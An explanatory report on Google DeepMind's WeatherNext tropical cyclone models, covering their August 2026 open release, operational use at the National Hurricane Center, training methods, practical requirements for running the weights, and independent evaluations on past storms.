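# How forecasters and researchers have used Google DeepMind's WeatherNext since its open release in August 2026

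## What Google DeepMind released and how its forecasts reach forecasters

WeatherNext is a family of AI weather models from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Some of them forecast tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific), predicting where a storm will go, how strong its winds will become and how far those winds will reach, up to 15 days ahead. On 6 August 2026 Google DeepMind published the code and trained weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) of several of these models, so that anyone could run them. By then forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) had been reading the forecasts for more than a year, because Google was running the model itself and sharing the output. Evidence that people read Google's forecasts is easily mistaken for evidence that they run its model, and vice versa.

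### What a cyclone forecast contains

The NHC issues an official forecast every six hours for each active storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the centre's yearly audit of its own accuracy, each forecast gives the storm's intensity and the position of its centre at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Intensity is the highest one-minute average wind near the surface. The line of successive positions is the track, and the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes is the lead time. The NHC also forecasts a storm's size, which matters because two storms with the same track and peak wind can threaten very different lengths of coast. It describes size with wind radii, which are the farthest distances that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots (39, 58 and 74 mph) reach in each of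 four quadrants.

Human forecasters write the official forecast. The model output that they consult on the way is guidance, and it comes from many sources that often disagree. Physics-based models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Consensus aids blend several models, and one of them, HCCA, weights its ingredients by past performance and tries to correct their biases. AI models start, like the physics-based ones, from an analysis (an estimate of the atmosphere's current state), but then apply relationships learned from decades of past weather. A forecaster may follow any of these, average them or overrule them. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett urged readers to focus on the official forecast, because over many storms it is more skilful and consistent than any single model. (The 2025 audit has a partial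 exception, and it is Google's model: its Atlantic track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones out to 72 hours.)

Guidance also has to be ready before the NHC publishes its forecast. For the 12:00 UTC cycle, the NHC publishes at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the main American global model is not ready until about 16:00. The centre therefore takes that model's previous run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00. The NHC's audit covers guidance that is ready in time, including these shifted versions, and lists the ensemble mean of Google's model as GDMI.

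An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, of the same situation. They differ because nobody knows the atmosphere's current state exactly and no model reproduces its behaviour perfectly. If 30 of 50 members bring a hurricane to Jamaica, a forecaster can read that as roughly a 60 per cent chance, provided that the spread among members matches the usual size of their errors. An ensemble whose members agree too closely is under-spread, and its probabilities are overconfident. The ensemble mean combines the members into one forecast. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper behind the August release, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) place the mean at the central point of the members' storm positions and compute it only while at least 30 per cent of the members still predict a storm.

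After a storm ends, analysts compile a best track, the record of its position and strength that forecasters use to score their forecasts. IBTrACS is the global collection of these records. Track error is the distance between the forecast centre and the best-track centre, and intensity error is the difference in peak wind. A best track is a smoothed reconstruction. Cangialosi and colleagues note that it may place a hurricane five to ten miles or more from a position known accurately at the time, if that position did not represent the storm's general motion. Because some seasons are easier to forecast than others, the NHC also reports skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than that of a simple baseline. For track, the baseline is a statistical model that uses no information about the current atmosphere. If its average error is 100 miles and the forecaster's is 40, the skill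 is 60 per cent.

### The August 2026 release and its main claim

Google DeepMind's announcement of 6 August, *WeatherNext* (2026), covered three models. WeatherNext Cyclones ran during the 2025 hurricane season, and the *Nature* paper reports its results. WeatherNext 2 is a closely related later version, which Google put into operation in October 2025. WeatherNext 2-mini is a compact version that runs in a free online notebook and uses a 111 km grid, compared with 28 km for the full models. The names vary by source. Google's developer page groups the cyclone models under WeatherNext 2, while Alet and colleagues call their small model WeatherNext Cyclones Mini. The licences allow others to reuse and adapt the material. Four weeks after the release, Google announced a successor in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

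The paper's main claim is that WeatherNext Cyclones' three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind extent are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The comparison uses several earlier models because no single one was best at everything. The main ones are ENS, the global ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF); HAFS-A, a high-resolution American hurricane model that covers only the Atlantic and East Pacific in these tests; and GenCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind.

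Alet and colleagues measured how many hours ahead each model could forecast before its average error passed a fixed limit. With the limit at 300 km of track error, WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 27 hours further ahead than ENS on the world's storms of 2023 and 2024. ENS itself had improved by about 22 hours between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024, which is the basis for Google's description of the advance as ten years of progress. For intensity, they set the limit at 15 knots and compared WeatherNext Cyclones with HWRF, an older regional hurricane model with a long record. WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 40 hours further ahead than HWRF, which had itself improved by 31 hours over roughly a decade. HWRF has newer successors, but in the NHC's Atlantic figures for 2023–2025 it was one of the two best individual models for intensity at most lead times.

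That decade of progress depends partly on ECMWF's work. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on ECMWF analyses and starts each forecast from one, so it benefits from improvements in physics-based forecasting, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge.

Google DeepMind's announcement gives the test years as 2023 to 2024 in the text, but a chart beside it covers 2023 to 2025. The *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies, explains the difference. The researchers added 2025 during revision, when that year's best tracks were still provisional and less reliable outside American waters. They therefore limited the 2025 test to Atlantic and East Pacific storms and to single best-estimate forecasts, leaving out the ensemble's probabilities. They let the editor decide which range of years the abstract and introduction should give. The gains of 27 and 40 hours are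 for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 test is narrower, but unlike the earlier test it includes the forecasts that Google issued in real time.

One referee also objected that it was unfair to compare an ensemble mean with a single run of a model such as HAFS, since averaging many members cancels out noise. Alet and colleagues concede that this gives ensemble means a systematic advantage, but reply that forecasters routinely use them this way and that the NHC scores both kinds side by side. This seems a good answer for forecasters deciding which forecast to trust, but a weaker one for researchers who want to know whether the underlying model is better than HAFS. In the comparison with ENS, Alet and colleagues gave ENS an advantage by treating its forecasts as available after 6 hours, when in practice forecasters usually wait 12.

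Another referee worried about the homogeneous comparison, the standard practice of scoring models only on cases that all of them forecast. This rule does not penalize a cautious model for missing many storms, so the referee also asked for each system's hit rate. The headline result therefore measures accuracy only on storms that every model in the comparison forecast, and leaves out how often each model detects a storm.

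### From Weather Lab to Hurricane Melissa

Google's cyclone forecasts were public more than a year before the open release of WeatherNext in August 2026. In Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, one of the presenters recalls an early preview for experts, where a hurricane specialist called the model's performance "potentially revolutionary". The specialist had once suggested in print that track forecasting might be near its limits. On 12 June 2025, Google publicly launched Weather Lab, a website that shows live cyclone forecasts. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) described an experimental model that produced 50 scenarios for each storm, and said that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center were already seeing its live output. The site also offered more than two years of past predictions that outsiders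 could download and check.

At launch, Google DeepMind reported that the model's five-day track forecasts in the North Atlantic and East Pacific were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of ENS, and about as accurate as ENS forecasts at three and a half days. That is an advantage of a day and a half, measured at one lead time in two ocean basins. The 2026 figure is a smaller advantage of one day, but it applies more broadly.

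The 2025 season was the first in which the NHC used AI models in real-time operations. GDMI was unavailable for the season's first two Atlantic storms and its first five in the East Pacific. WUSF (2025), a public broadcaster in Florida, nonetheless reported that the centre referred to the model in many of its forecast discussions, the short texts in which forecasters explain their reasoning. On 25 September, Google replaced the tracker, the software that turns the neural network's gridded output into storm tracks, but did not change the network. The real-time record for 2025 therefore mixes two versions of the system. Alet and colleagues found that the new tracker noticeably improved intensity forecasts and greatly improved wind radii.

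Hurricane Melissa became the best-known case. When the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued its first advisory on the storm on 21 October 2025, steering winds were weak, the models disagreed widely, and nobody knew how quickly the storm would develop. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a set of slides by Reinhart, a senior NHC specialist, traces the official forecasts. Five days before landfall, Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, and the NHC forecast a hurricane with 125-knot winds over western Jamaica. A day later it forecast the landfall position to within 11 nautical miles (20 km). It gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would strike as a Category 5 storm, the highest class. Melissa came ashore near New Hope on 28 October with winds of 185 mph, according to the NHC's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). At least 95 people died across the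 Caribbean, according to the NHC count reported in FOX Weather's *Hurricane Melissa ties record for strongest hurricane in Atlantic history*.

Google DeepMind says the model helped the NHC by predicting both Melissa's landfall in Jamaica and its rapid intensification, which means a rise in peak wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Melissa's wind rose by 55 knots. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), the model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. The scores fit this account for track, where Reinhart ranks GDMI first among the models and level with the official forecast or slightly ahead of it. They fit less well for intensity, which is what people remember about Melissa. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all of the guidance out to 96 hours, so the forecasters were improving on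 the guidance.

NHC forecasters write each forecast once, with all the guidance in front of them, so no one can observe what they would have written without Google's model. Judgments of how much the model contributed therefore depend on the accounts of those involved. Hogsett, who is more cautious than Google, says the AI models identified Melissa's likely track and intensity early, but that traditional models did better in other cases and the NHC does not like to judge a new tool by one success.

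For the 2026 season, Google enlarged the live ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 to catch rare outcomes. An outcome with a one per cent chance will appear in an average of 0.5 members out of 50, but in 10 out of 1,000, which is enough to notice and map. Because the extra members come from the same model, they show its range of possible outcomes in more detail but don't correct its errors.

### The paper's authors and its outside judges

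Much of the expert praise for WeatherNext comes from people who helped write the *Nature* paper. Its co-authors include Hogsett, John Cangialosi, David Zelinsky and Jonathan Martinez from the NHC. Martinez also belongs to the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) at Colorado State University, as do co-authors Kate Musgrave, Mark DeMaria and James Franklin. Two other co-authors, Caroline Bain and Helen Titley, are from the UK Met Office. When Google opened Weather Lab, it quoted Musgrave, whose team had found "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models". Local 10 based its ranking of the season's models on analyses by Franklin, a retired NHC chief forecaster. Cangialosi and Martinez are the first two names on the NHC's audit of the 2025 season.

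An assessment from the NHC, CIRA or the Met Office cannot count as independent confirmation of a paper that their staff co-wrote. That doesn't make their figures wrong. Their staff are among the people best placed to judge a hurricane model, and anyone with the archived forecasts and the best tracks can recompute the errors. The audit also includes results unfavourable to Google, such as the East Pacific intensity forecasts, where regional hurricane models beat GDMI beyond 48 hours.

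The closest thing to an outside assessment from before the release came from an anonymous referee in the *Peer Review File*. The referee had tested the live forecasts in separate research projects and found them better than existing models at giving probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification, but gave no figures.

### Live feed and open weights

That referee's test was possible because Google distributes its forecasts through a live feed that does not use the released files. Google takes the latest ECMWF analysis, runs the ensemble, starts the tracker from current reports of each storm's position, and distributes the results through Weather Lab and to partners such as the NHC. Recipients need no special hardware, but they cannot choose which version of the model is running.

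To use the open weights, a user downloads the files, finds a suitable analysis to start from, runs the model on owned or rented machines, and is responsible for the output. The user can also rerun old storms, change the starting conditions or retrain the model for one region, none of which is possible with a feed of finished forecasts. Google's cloud service is a middle option that doesn't require the weights. According to the authors' reply to their referees, users can submit their own starting conditions and get back weather fields from a model that Google hosts.

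Google computes the GDMI forecasts in NHC records. It had been issuing live forecasts for almost fourteen months before it published the weights, and it could have continued even if nobody had downloaded them. An excellent GDMI forecast for a storm in September 2026 is therefore evidence about Google's operation, and its date alone does not show that the release contributed to it. For example, the anonymous referee had already tested the live forecasts before noting in a later report that the code supplied for review contained neither the model's architecture nor its weights.

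A good score for Google's live system also doesn't guarantee the same performance from the released files. Google can alter its system at any time, as it did in September 2025, and Alet and colleagues used 256 of Google's specialised AI chips in parallel for the 1,000-member ensemble. A weather service that runs a few dozen members from a different analysis has a different product and must test it separately. Evidence that someone has used the open weights needs to include who ran the model, which released version they used and what analysis they started from.

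## Running the released model

Anyone who only wants Google's forecast for a storm can download the predicted tracks from Weather Lab without running the model. The tracks, including those of each ensemble member, come as CSV files or in ATCF, a format that hurricane forecasters use. Running the released weights takes more work, and the first step is to choose a version.

### Versions and licences

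Google lists three generations of open WeatherNext models. It recommends WeatherNext 2 for research and for running locally, and keeps the two older models, WeatherNext Graph and WeatherNext Gen, for comparison with their original papers.

The choice between WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones hardly matters for storms. The two models had the same training procedure and nearly the same data, and *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes their performance as extremely similar. Unlike WeatherNext Cyclones, WeatherNext 2 also takes in and predicts wind at 100 metres, which is useful for wind farms.

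The date the training data ends matters more. The *WeatherNext Cyclones* page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, accompanies an outside developer's conversion of the weights. It lists three sets of weights, trained on data up to the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024. A researcher who wants to test the model on the storms of 2024 needs the set whose data ends in 2023, because the newest set was trained on those storms and its errors on them would be misleadingly small. For a storm happening now, the newest set is the natural choice.

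WeatherNext 2-mini is for trying things out. It has one network of 57 million parameters, while the full models have four networks of 184 million each. Alet and colleagues warn that the mini version does not reflect the full model's skill. Its original file names begin with "WeatherNextCyclones_Mini", according to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2 Mini* page.

Google publishes the code and notebooks under Apache 2.0 and everything else, including the weights, under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0). Both licences allow commercial use and modified versions, and CC BY requires users to credit Google and mark their changes. Google DeepMind lists operational forecasting as an intended use. Neither licence provides a warranty, so a weather service that bases a warning on its own run bears the risk.

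Google's finished forecasts come with tighter conditions. Google applies special real-time terms to each WeatherNext 3 forecast until one hour after the time it predicts, and CC BY after that. A service that computes its own forecasts from the open weights avoids the real-time terms, but it still needs the right to use someone's analysis as a starting point.

### The data a forecast starts from

Each run starts from two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Alet and colleagues list the required variables in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. At 13 pressure levels, from near the ground to about 20 km up, the model needs temperature, humidity, geopotential (in effect, the height of the pressure level) and three components of wind. At the surface it needs air temperature, wind, sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature. The user also supplies fixed maps of terrain and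 coastline, and the time of day and year. The model predicts rainfall but does not need it as an input.

The full models need all these inputs on a 0.25-degree grid, which has about a million points. Google designed them to start from the same analysis as HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution global forecast. This analysis is available for 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC. ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, has the same variables and supplied most of the training data, but it is not available in real time, and the final stage of training used HRES data.

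Small differences between ERA5 and HRES can spoil a run. For example, ERA5 leaves sea surface temperature blank over land, while HRES has a placeholder number there. Alet and colleagues replaced both with the lowest sea surface temperature in a sample of ERA5. Anyone who prepares the inputs with different software has to do the same, or the network will receive values over land that were not in its training data.

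### The functional generative network

WeatherNext uses a functional generative network (FGN) to turn one analysis into many forecasts. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) first described the method for general weather in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, before they added storms. Google's previous ensemble model, GenCast, starts each step from random noise and refines it into a weather map over about 40 passes through the network. An FGN needs only one pass per step and is about eight times faster than GenCast, even though it is larger and takes steps half as long.

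Google trained four networks separately, with the same design and data but different random starting values. The networks make somewhat different errors, and these differences give a rough measure of how much a forecast depends on chance in training. Each ensemble member uses one of the four networks for the whole forecast.

At every six-hour step, the program draws 32 random numbers for each member. The network uses them to stretch and shift the values in its normalisation layers, which keep internal values within a stable range. This is much like running a slightly altered network. The network takes these numbers and the last two weather states and produces the state six hours later. The program then replaces the older state with the new one and repeats. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, and small early differences between members can grow into different storm tracks.

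The same 32 random numbers apply everywhere on the globe, which matters because training scores each place and variable separately and doesn't directly require neighbouring points to fit together. If every grid point had its own random numbers, the forecast could have the right odds at each point and still contain no recognisable storm. With only 32 numbers to vary about 87 million output values, the easiest way for the network to do well everywhere may be to learn how the values vary together. Alet and colleagues offer this as speculation and say it guarantees nothing. They also found faint honeycomb patterns in some humidity maps, matching the mesh on which the network computes, and suspect that 32 numbers may be slightly too few.

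### How training rewards an honest spread

The score that the networks learn to minimise is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble of M members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y, it is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of members, so that each pair counts twice. The first term is the members' average error. The second is half their average distance from one another, and subtracting it gives credit for spread. Lower scores are better.

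Suppose three members forecast peak winds of 90, 100 and 110 knots, and the storm reaches 120. The errors are 30, 20 and 10 knots, an average of 20. The differences between members are 10, 10 and 20, which add up to 80 when each is counted twice. Dividing 80 by 2 × 3², or 18, gives 4.4. Subtracting this from the average error of 20 gives a CRPS of about 15.6 knots.

Now suppose that the members forecast 99, 100 and 101 knots. The average error is still 20, but the spread term is only 8/18, or 0.4, so the CRPS rises to about 19.6. Both ensembles have a mean of 100 knots and miss by the same amount, but the second scores worse because its members are clustered tightly around the wrong value. If the storm had reached 100 knots, the tight ensemble would have scored 0.2 and the wide one 2.2, so a wider spread doesn't always improve the score.

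In training, Google used just two members per example and a "fair" version of the score, which divides the second sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². With two members, this doubles the credit for spread. The ordinary formula would give too little credit for spread in such a small ensemble, and the networks would learn to produce forecasts that are too similar.

### Training on weather and storms together

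Google first trained the networks on weather data alone, then on weather data and IBTrACS storm records together. It trained them to chain forecast steps only in the last stage, in sequences of up to eight steps, or two days. Forecasts for days 3 to 15 therefore rely on the networks staying accurate well beyond the longest sequence they were trained on.

Storm records are scarce, with fewer than 5,000 storms from IBTrACS, while a single weather analysis has a million grid points. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers argue that what a network learns about the atmosphere in general carries over to storms. They also gave storm location, wind speed and pressure extra weight in training because storms cover little of the globe.

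A referee asked Alet and colleagues why they had not trained a good weather model and then added a separate storm module, given that the storm predictions never feed back into the weather predictions. Their two comparisons only partly answer this, because neither includes a separately trained storm module. The first applied the same conventional tracker to networks trained with and without storms. Storm training reduced track errors slightly, with a statistically significant difference only at lead times of about five to seven days, and barely changed intensity errors. The second replaced the conventional tracker with the network's own storm predictions, which consistently improved intensity predictions. The open weights would let another laboratory test a separate module.

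### Getting a storm track out of the model

At each step, the model produces ordinary weather maps and 16 storm maps. One storm map gives the chance that a storm is centred near each point. The others give the storm's peak wind, central pressure, distance from the centre to the strongest winds, and 12 wind radii.

The two kinds of map can give different strengths for the same hurricane. A 28 km grid is too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest winds, so the highest wind on the weather map is usually too low. The network learned the storm maps from best-track values, so it can predict peak winds that are too high for the weather map to represent. But the values on a storm map are hypothetical. The peak-wind map, for example, gives the wind a storm would have at each point if it were centred there. A user who looked only for the highest value could therefore report a violent storm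 in a part of the ocean where there is none.

Google's tracker avoids this by starting from the storm's known position. It gets the position from TCVitals, a feed of current storm reports, in real time and from IBTrACS for past storms. The tracker then follows the patch of high storm probability from step to step and reads off the other values at the centre, interpolating between grid points. The tracker Google used until September 2025 averaged values around the centre instead, which blurred the wind radii, and anyone writing a new tracker could easily make the same mistake.

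The network itself does not receive the storm's reported position or intensity, so it has to estimate the storm's current strength from the analysis. The peak winds it predicts are one-minute averages, as in the US definition, so an agency that uses ten-minute averages has to convert them.

### Computing power

The full model takes about a minute to produce one 15-day forecast on a TPU v5p, one of Google's AI chips. For its 50-member ensemble, Google runs 16 members on each of the four networks, using 64 chips in parallel, and then keeps 12 or 13 from each. A laboratory with one such chip could produce 50 members in under an hour, fast enough to update forecasts every six hours. A thousand members would take about 17 hours.

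The model also runs on other hardware. According to Hugging Face, the converted version needs roughly 50 GB of memory for one member at full resolution, which is too much for ordinary graphics cards but not for the larger ones in data centres. Running the members one after another keeps memory use at that level. On an ordinary processor (CPU), a single six-hour forecast step took 96 seconds. At that rate, one 15-day forecast would take just over an hour and a half, and 50 members would take more than three days. That might be fast enough for studying a single past storm, but it is too slow for live forecasting.

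WeatherNext 2-mini takes 20 to 25 seconds per forecast on an older TPU and can run on a small graphics card. Training takes much more computing. The researchers told their referees that each full-size network took about four days to train, and put the computing at 560 chip-days. They also promised to publish a minimal training pipeline with the code. Adapting the existing weights should take far less computing than training from scratch.

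### What can go wrong

The most common problem is late data. According to Rasp and colleagues, ECMWF produces an analysis every six hours, includes observations from up to three hours after its nominal time, and then takes about three hours to finish and publish it. The newest available analysis is therefore always 6 to 12 hours old. In their tests, Alet and colleagues took the forecast from six hours earlier and shifted it to match the storm's latest reported position and strength, much as the NHC does with its late models. A service that runs the weights has to add this step itself, or its forecasts will look worse than they should when compared with GDMI.

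Starting from a different analysis is riskier. The networks finished their training on ECMWF's operational analyses, so their accuracy with another centre's analysis needs to be tested. ECMWF's own analyses have also changed, because it introduced a new version of its forecasting system on 12 May 2026, long after the period covered by the open models' training data. Google included data from the new version when it trained WeatherNext 3, but people who run the open weights today start from a kind of analysis that was not in the open models' training data. Rasp and colleagues compared the live models over six weeks in July and August 2026, but they assessed general weather, not storms, so their comparison doesn't measure how much the change affects cyclone forecasts.

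All members also start from the same analysis. If that analysis places a hurricane 50 km too far west, every member begins with that error. The researchers accepted a referee's point that their method does not represent uncertainty about the starting state. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, represents this uncertainty by starting its members from slightly different states. A user of the open weights could try the same, but the networks learned how much spread to produce from a single analysis, so varying the starting state as well might make the ensemble too wide.

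A small ensemble can miss a dangerous outcome. If an outcome has a 10 per cent chance, a ten-member ensemble will miss it about 35 per cent of the time, and a 50-member ensemble about 0.5 per cent of the time. Ten members from a single network are worse than ten split among the four networks, because they leave out the differences between networks.

Laboratories that retrain the model also risk getting a network that produces some unstable forecasts, as Alet and colleagues did during development. A quick look at a few forecasts might have missed the problem, but they found it by checking how much fine detail the forecasts contained on average over a year. They then replaced the network with one trained from a different random start.

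A weather service that runs the weights also depends on physics-based forecasting, because ECMWF uses a physics-based model to produce the analysis that the forecast starts from, and any biases in that analysis can pass into the forecast. A country can use WeatherNext to forecast cyclones without its own supercomputer, but only while another institution runs the physics-based model on one.

### How WeatherNext 3 compares

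WeatherNext 3 is partly an attempt to reduce dependence on ECMWF data. It still uses that data but adds satellite images about an hour old, and it can start a new forecast every hour. The model is also larger and produces finer surface maps. Rasp and colleagues trained two networks instead of four and made up for the lost variety by randomly switching off parts of the network for each ensemble member.

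| Version | Grid | Networks | End of training data | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 28 km | 4 | 2022, 2023 or 2024 | Yes |
| WeatherNext 2 | 28 km | 4 | 2024 | Yes |
| WeatherNext 2-mini | 111 km | 1 | 2022 or 2023 | Yes |
| WeatherNext 3 | About 10 km for surface weather, 28 km higher up | 2 | June 2026 | Not on Google's list |

WeatherNext 3 forecasts cyclones modestly better than WeatherNext 2. Rasp and colleagues compared the two on 2024 storms from every ocean basin, using a version trained only on data up to the end of 2023. They promise substantially better cyclone forecasts in the introduction to their paper, but in the results section they describe the improvements in track and intensity as "relatively small, but consistent". Forecasts of wind extent improved more, mainly between one and three days ahead.

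WeatherNext 3 was also generally more under-spread than WeatherNext 2 for intensity and wind extent. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network has begun to overfit its few storm records. WeatherNext 3 is probably the better model for forecasters who use only the ensemble mean. But its greater overconfidence could cancel some of the gain for those who need the chance of hurricane-force winds at a particular port, and the older open model may be a reasonable choice for them.

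Outsiders do not seem to be able to run WeatherNext 3 themselves. Google's list of open models did not include it in late November 2026, almost three months after the announcement. Google offers its forecasts through cloud services to users who request access. The company recommends WeatherNext 3 for all new projects, but still points people who want to run a model themselves to WeatherNext 2.

### Who has run the weights

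There seem to be few documented runs by people outside Google. One referee ran the demonstration notebook during peer review but didn't have the model's weights, so the test covered only the supporting tools.

A developer with the username kashif published a conversion of the model on Hugging Face. It runs in PyTorch, a common framework for AI research, through Hugging Face's Transformers library, although the library's maintainers had not yet merged the code into a regular release. The developer tested WeatherNext Cyclones on a single six-hour step from 7 October 2024, when Hurricane Milton was active. The error in air temperature near the ground was 0.8°C, compared with 2.6°C for a forecast that assumed no change.

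The developer calls this a smoke test, a check that the software works at all, and it should not count as more. The weights were trained on data through the end of 2024, which included the test day. The same test of WeatherNext 2 Mini used weights whose training data ended in 2023 and also gave an error of 0.8°C, on a coarser grid. Neither test produced a storm track, because the conversion leaves out Google's tracker, which users have to get from the original repository.

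Other people may well be using the weights without publishing anything, since the licences do not require them to report their runs. A more informative test would be to forecast a storm that occurred after the training cut-off and publish the resulting tracks next to Google's.

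## Testing the model on past storms

Weather services usually want to know how a new model would have done on past storms before they rely on it. The quickest way to check this for WeatherNext is to score forecasts that Google has already computed. The two outside tests with the most published detail both did this, so neither tested the released weights directly.

### The Albany study

Professor Brian Tang of the University at Albany in New York led the outside test with the most storms, published in *Geophysical Research Letters* in November 2026. No one at Albany co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so the study is more independent than the assessments from the NHC and CIRA.

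According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the study began as a project in Tang's graduate class. The team compared the model's forecasts with observations of 385 tropical cyclones around the world between June 2022 and May 2026. Overall, the model did better than the US government's operational hurricane models at every interval from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as human forecasters. The report's headline could be misread to mean that the model beat the official human forecasts as well.

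The model predicted rapid intensification at least as reliably as the leading existing tools and gave fewer false alarms. But it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, its accuracy varied between oceans, and its range of probabilities was too narrow.

商傳媒 gives no error figures, so it is unclear from its report how much more accurate the model was. The report also doesn't name the hurricane models or give the number of storms in that comparison.

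It is also unclear from the news report whether the team ran the open weights or used archived forecasts. An archive seems more likely. Google had released the weights only three and a half months before the report, and the team would have had to compute the forecasts, analyse them and get a paper through peer review in that time. If the team used ten starting times per storm, it would have needed 3,850 ensembles. One of Google's chips takes 50 minutes to produce a 50-member ensemble, so it would need more than four months to produce them all. Google DeepMind (2025) had offered an archive of past cyclone tracks for this kind of test since it opened Weather Lab.

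The answer matters most for the storms of 2022, because all three published sets of weights were trained on data that runs to the end of that year or later. If the team used any of them for June to December 2022, the first seven of the study's 48 months, it tested the model on storms in the model's training data. Google may have used an earlier version to produce its archived forecasts for 2022, but its own published tests begin with 2023. This problem doesn't affect the storms of 2025 and 2026.

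### A test on the storms of 2025

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the most detailed outside test of the model. It compares WeatherNext 2 with GenCast and with ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The researchers, from the French computer science institute INRIA, the insurer AXA and the Sorbonne, tested forecasts from Google's public WeatherNext 2 archive on the 53 storms of 2025 that reached hurricane strength. The paper also covers 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, but the researchers did not test WeatherNext 2 on those.

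For each storm, the test used a single 15-day forecast from each system. Each forecast had 49 members and started about 12 hours before the first recorded wind. Forecasters tracking a hurricane near land get a new forecast every six hours, so the test evaluates early warning more than forecasting in the last days before landfall.

Chalumeau and colleagues looked for storms in the ordinary weather maps with TempestExtremes, a program that finds centres of low pressure with warm air above them and joins these centres into tracks. They used the same method for all three ensembles. Because they did not use Google's storm maps or its tracker, the results apply to WeatherNext 2's general weather forecasts, not to the cyclone forecasts that the NHC receives.

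Most studies score a track forecast by the distance between the observed storm and the ensemble mean, which can mislead when the members' tracks diverge. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the ENS members split into several clusters, and the mean of such an ensemble can fall where hardly any member forecasts the storm.

Chalumeau and colleagues therefore turned the members' positions into a smooth probability map. They placed a bell-shaped hill of probability on each member's storm position, averaged the hills, and read off the height of the map where the storm really was. With p for that height at each lead time and T for the number of lead times, the score is

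NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p

This is the negative log-likelihood, and lower scores are better. An ensemble scores well if many members are close to the true position, and badly if they cluster tightly in the wrong place, because the map then gives the true position almost no probability.

| Ensemble | Mean track score | Share of storms with the best score | Members with a matching storm |
|---|---|---|---|
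| WeatherNext 2 | 12.13 | 59% | 78.9% |
| GenCast | 12.55 | 34% | 78.0% |
| ENS | 13.06 | 7% | 66.2% |

WeatherNext 2 beat ENS on about 90 per cent of the storms. Their mean scores differ by 0.93. The scores are natural logarithms, so WeatherNext 2 typically put about 2.5 times as much probability density at the storm's true position as ENS did. For a square 100 km on a side around the true centre, that is roughly 5 per cent of the probability for WeatherNext 2 and 2 per cent for ENS.

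WeatherNext 2's lead over GenCast is much less certain. WeatherNext 2 beat GenCast on 25 of 41 storms (61 per cent). If the two models were equally good, WeatherNext 2 would still do better on at least 25 storms about one time in ten.

These scores cover 41 of the 53 storms. Chalumeau and colleagues kept a storm only if every ensemble had at least ten members with a matching storm at five or more of the same lead times. The track score also excluded members that produced no storm, so an ensemble could miss a storm in 39 of its 49 members and still get an excellent score from the other ten.

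The detection rates in the last column of the table partly make up for this, because they cover all 53 storms. When Chalumeau and colleagues ran the same tracking program on ECMWF's analyses, it found 96 per cent of the storms, so the program accounts for only a small part of the misses. But the rates count only storms that happened, so an ensemble that produced too many storms would do well on this measure. The researchers could not explain why the rate for ENS was lower than the 72 per cent it reached on the storms of 2021 to 2023.

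WeatherNext 2 also located the strongest winds around storms well. Chalumeau and colleagues marked the windiest tenth of the area around each storm, using a separate threshold for each ensemble so that a forecast with weak winds could still get the location right. WeatherNext 2 best matched the windiest area in ECMWF's analysis at nearly all lead times. Its advantage over ENS on CRPS was larger around cyclones than globally. These results are evidence against the common suspicion that AI models do well on average weather but fail on extremes, at least on location.

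### Weak peak winds

The forecasts were less accurate for peak wind. At short and intermediate lead times, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds around the storm by similar amounts, while ENS stayed within 10 per cent of ECMWF's analysis. The shortfall is presumably larger when measured against the actual winds in hurricanes, because an analysis on a 28 km grid also misses the strongest winds.

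The training data may be part of the cause. Most of it came from ERA5, in which cyclone winds are weaker than in the operational analyses that Google used to finish the training. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the winds and pressures in WeatherNext 2's storms were still closer to ERA5's than to those in the operational analyses. They suggest that the early training still influences the model, but do not claim to have shown this.

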